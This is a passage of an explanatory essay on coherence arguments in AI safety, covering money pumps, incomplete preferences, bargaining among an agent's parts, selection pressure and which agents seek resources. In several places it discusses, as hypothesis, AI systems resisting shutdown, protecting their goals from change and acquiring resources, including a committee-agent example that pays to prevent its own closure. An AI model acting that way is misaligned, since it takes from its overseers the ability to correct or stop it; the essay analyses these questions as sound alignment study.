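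### Replies to Thornley

The dispute has continued since. *Coherence Arguments*, an index of forum posts on the subject, includes a 2024 post by the user sunwillrise. The post's title is a question about what coherence arguments actually prove about how agents behave.

One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* thinks Thornley is arguing about words, because there are theorems relevant to whether agents are coherent, even if they don't prove everything people want in practice. This is a fair objection to the title, since we could turn any money-pump argument into a theorem by adding its assumptions as premises. But we would still have to ask whether a given agent meets those premises.

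Completeness is a reasonable assumption for an agent that scores every outcome with one number, because its designer has built completeness in. The assumption is much less obviously reasonable for an agent whose preferences come from several sources. An argument meant to predict what any capable agent will be like can't simply assume completeness, since that is the property in dispute.

The reader also asks Thornley for a concrete and sensible example of a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. This is the hardest of the three replies to answer, because the agents that Thornley and his colleagues trained are small, and tests of larger models mostly force the models to choose.

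Suppose a company has three directors, who rank three projects as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so its preferences form a cycle. If the board required unanimity, it couldn't rank any of these projects above another. It would be slow to change course, but nobody could charge it a fee for each switch until it was back where it started. Companies that decide by majority vote survive in competitive markets even though their preferences can cycle, and so do partnerships that need every partner's consent. These examples show that a system can be useful without a utility function, but not that a far more capable system would still leave some options unranked.

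#### Pressure towards coherence

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* presents a more modest version of the coherence argument that doesn't need a theorem. It argues that agents have an incentive to become more coherent. This incentive may not change a particular agent at a particular time, and it may be too weak to matter much. It also applies only to agents whose own choices could frustrate their preferences.

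This version also answers a common objection, that any behaviour fits some utility function if we describe the outcomes in enough detail. The academic might value contract A more after three swaps, and a robot that only twitches might value twitching. Katja Grace replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely. She adds that an observer may be able to describe behaviour as coherent when it isn't.

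The objection also loses its force if we limit what the agent can care about. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth considers agents whose actions have fully predictable results and whose values depend only on how things stand at a final time. Suppose an agent pays $1 to end up in a red room when a blue one is free, but from a different starting point pays $1 to end up in the blue room when the red one is free. If it values money and cares only about where it ends up and how much it has left, no utility function fits its choices. Limiting what agents can care about makes the theory more informative, but it is an assumption about what they want and needs its own evidence.

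#### What protection is worth

Even a real vulnerability may not be worth fixing. A philosopher argued in 2023 that advanced AI systems probably won't avoid every possible exploitation, because the drawbacks of doing so would outweigh the benefits.

An agent with exploitable preferences loses resources to a money pump only if a trader knows those preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. If the preferences are exploitable only in trades of a rare mineral, someone without the mineral can't exploit them. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Wentworth says that a system is acting like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it, and Soares adds that this makes it agent-like only with respect to you.

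A perfect expected utility maximizer can still be exploited. Fraudsters can do it with false information, investors with better information, and powerful states with threats. An agent might therefore do better to spend its time learning about finance than removing a harmless cycle from its preferences. Exact maximization is also impossibly hard to compute if the agent describes the world in enough detail, so a real agent could only approximate it.

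An agent that builds its own successor has another reason for caution. If the academic who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A built a successor without the preference for C over A, the successor might pay to swap C for A, which the academic considers worse. A successor that added the committee members' scores together would pay to swap A for B, which the first member would oppose even if the swap were free.

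Agents still have an incentive to avoid losses, but these considerations suggest that it is strongest when the losses are large, likely and easy to prevent. A planning rule may prevent many of these losses without removing any preference gaps.

### Three routes to a utility function

If theorems alone don't give an agent a utility function, its preferences have to change for it to have one. The agent might change them by reasoning, its parts might change them by bargaining, or something outside it might change them by selection or design. Each of these processes needs different assumptions.

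| Route | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| The agent's own reasoning | The agent notices its losses, can change its preferences, and can't avoid the losses more cheaply by planning |
| Bargaining among its parts | The parts have their own utility functions, know enough about one another, can enforce agreements, and can agree on a plan that fits one set of beliefs |
| Selection or design | Preference gaps are costly by whatever measure decides which agents survive, or a designer wants to remove them |

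#### The agent's own reasoning

An agent has to judge a change to its preferences by the preferences it already has. If those preferences are cyclic, its judgments can conflict. The academic prefers contract A to contract A less $60, but can also get from A to A less $60 by a series of swaps that each look like an improvement. By reasoning through such a series, the academic could justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

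An agent whose preferences have gaps but no cycles doesn't have this problem. It may still miss a gain, but that gives it a reason to change its plan rather than its preferences, unless planning is too difficult or takes too many resources.

Agents may also have a reason to resist change. In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo returns to his earlier argument that as AI systems become more intelligent, they will make their goals more systematic, until they want only to fill the universe with copies of some simple pattern. He says that people might prevent this, or the systems themselves might. The second possibility draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents with widely different goals will all tend to protect them, since an agent that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it. As Thornley concedes, though, an agent with a preference gap may be indifferent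 to losing it, so the tendency to protect goals could fail to preserve the gaps that their defenders need agents to keep.

#### Bargaining among parts

The randomized pizza contract shows how bargaining can close gaps in a committee's preferences when its members can foresee their choices and keep their promises. Ngo still argued in 2025 that a single utility function is often a poor way for members to combine.

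Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each values a second slice as much as the first. If they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to who gets the cake, so a tiny bribe could persuade it to give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin instead, but the loser would then want to break the agreement.

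Ngo proposes that members bargain over how to make decisions instead of over the decisions themselves. For example, Alice could cut a cake and let Bob choose a piece. If she cuts it evenly, she gets half whatever he does, and neither has to trust the other's report of how much they like cake. The same procedure will work for cakes they haven't thought of yet. It can be unfair if Alice knows that Bob likes only the icing, but it doesn't need a joint utility function.

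Bargaining can also improve a procedure. Suppose two members each write down an option, and a fair draw decides which one they carry out. Each member's favourite is worth 10 to them and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 8 to both. If each writes down their favourite, both expect 5, but if they agree to write down the compromise, both get 8. One reader doubts that a coalition like this would be stable, and expects its members to pick a leader at random and let the leader decide everything. In this example, that would lower each member's expected value from 8 to 5.

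The weighted-sum theorem would still apply to Ngo's members if they shared beliefs and could list every future decision, but he objects that they can't make such a list. They use a procedure in place of a full plan, and its results over the years may not fit one set of weights. Ngo hasn't yet formalized his theory, so it is unclear when a group would do better with a procedure than with a utility function.

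#### Selection and design

Competition may favour some kinds of preferences even if no agent adopts them through reasoning. A comment on *Agency and Coherence* compares agents to fires. A fire turns a little heat into more heat, and an agent turns a little money, knowledge and energy into more of each. Competition would then favour the agents that are best at this.

Suppose a timber merchant who cares only about money owns an estate that grows by 10% a year. A committee of two owns the neighbouring estate. One member wants money, and the other vetoes felling the oldest trees, so their estate grows by 5% a year. If both estates start at the same size, hers will be about four times as large as theirs after 30 years.

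The committee falls behind because its preferences about the old trees get in the way of making money. An owner with complete preferences who valued old trees above everything would fall behind too, while a committee whose members agreed about money and had a gap only about what colour to paint the barn would keep up with the merchant. Selection for wealth therefore favours agents that pursue wealth, and it removes preference gaps only where they interfere with that.

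Developers can select for anything that training can measure. Training a system on a single reward may well give it complete preferences over whatever affects that reward. A developer who wants the system to leave its shutdown button alone can instead try to train gaps into its preferences, as Thornley proposes. We can't infer from the coherence argument which approach a developer will choose.

### Which agents want more resources

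Writers on AI safety care about utility functions mainly because, they often argue, a system that maximizes expected utility will try to gain resources and avoid being shut down, since both help with almost any goal. If this behavior depended on having a utility function, replacing the utility function with a committee might remove the danger.

An agent can have a utility function without wanting resources. A chess program can play far better than any person while searching only legal moves. It never distracts its opponent or takes over more computers. In 2026, a critic of the coherence argument described a trading agent that scores 1 for copying a profit-seeking agent's trades when they are legal, 1 for doing nothing when they aren't, and 0 for any other action. This agent maximizes expected utility, but it won't break the law to make money.

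Such agents may be harder to train. A developer can measure a trading agent's profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The critic suggests first training an agent to make profits and then training a second one to copy its acceptable actions, which might roughly double the cost. The critic thinks companies would often pay this because customers don't want an agent that might do anything to reach its goal. This is less certain if companies are racing one another or AI systems are designing their own successors.

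An agent also doesn't need a utility function to want resources. Suppose a committee of two runs a steelworks that has 10 tonnes of steel. The first member wants cars, the second wants bridges, and each member's utility is the number of tonnes used for their purpose. Writing the tonnes for cars first, the committee has a gap between a split of (7, 3) and a split of (3, 7). The gap remains if the first split gets an extra tonne for cars, because the second member still prefers (3, 7) to (8, 3).

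The members have agreed to split whatever steel they have equally. The table compares their present position, worth (5, 5), with four opportunities.

| Opportunity | Members' expected utilities | Committee's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 4 tonnes | (7, 7) | Accept |
| Gamble everything on an 80% chance of 20 tonnes | (8, 8) | Accept |
| Let someone close the steelworks | (0, 0) | Refuse |
| Pay 1 tonne to prevent a certain closure | (4.5, 4.5), compared with (0, 0) | Accept |

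The two members disagree about cars and bridges, but both can use more steel, and neither can use any if the steelworks closes. They therefore agree on every vote, so the veto rule and a planning rule give the same results. The committee seeks resources and resists closure as readily as a single maximizer would.

A committee that requires unanimity seeks more resources when its members are better at making deals to share what they gain. Suppose a new machine that is better at making cars would change two members' position from (5, 5) to (9, 4), measured in tonnes. The second member would veto it. If the first member can give the second 2.5 tonnes, both end up with 6.5 and both want the machine.

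A member with different aims could block the others. Suppose a third member doesn't want steel but objects to taking it from other people. The committee could take 4 tonnes from a neighbour, changing its members' utilities from (5, 5, 0) to (7, 7, −3). The third member vetoes this. If the members had already replaced their vetoes with an equally weighted sum of their utilities, the committee would take the steel, because the total would rise from 10 to 11. The veto protects the neighbour only because one member cares about the neighbour and the others can't overrule or buy off that member.
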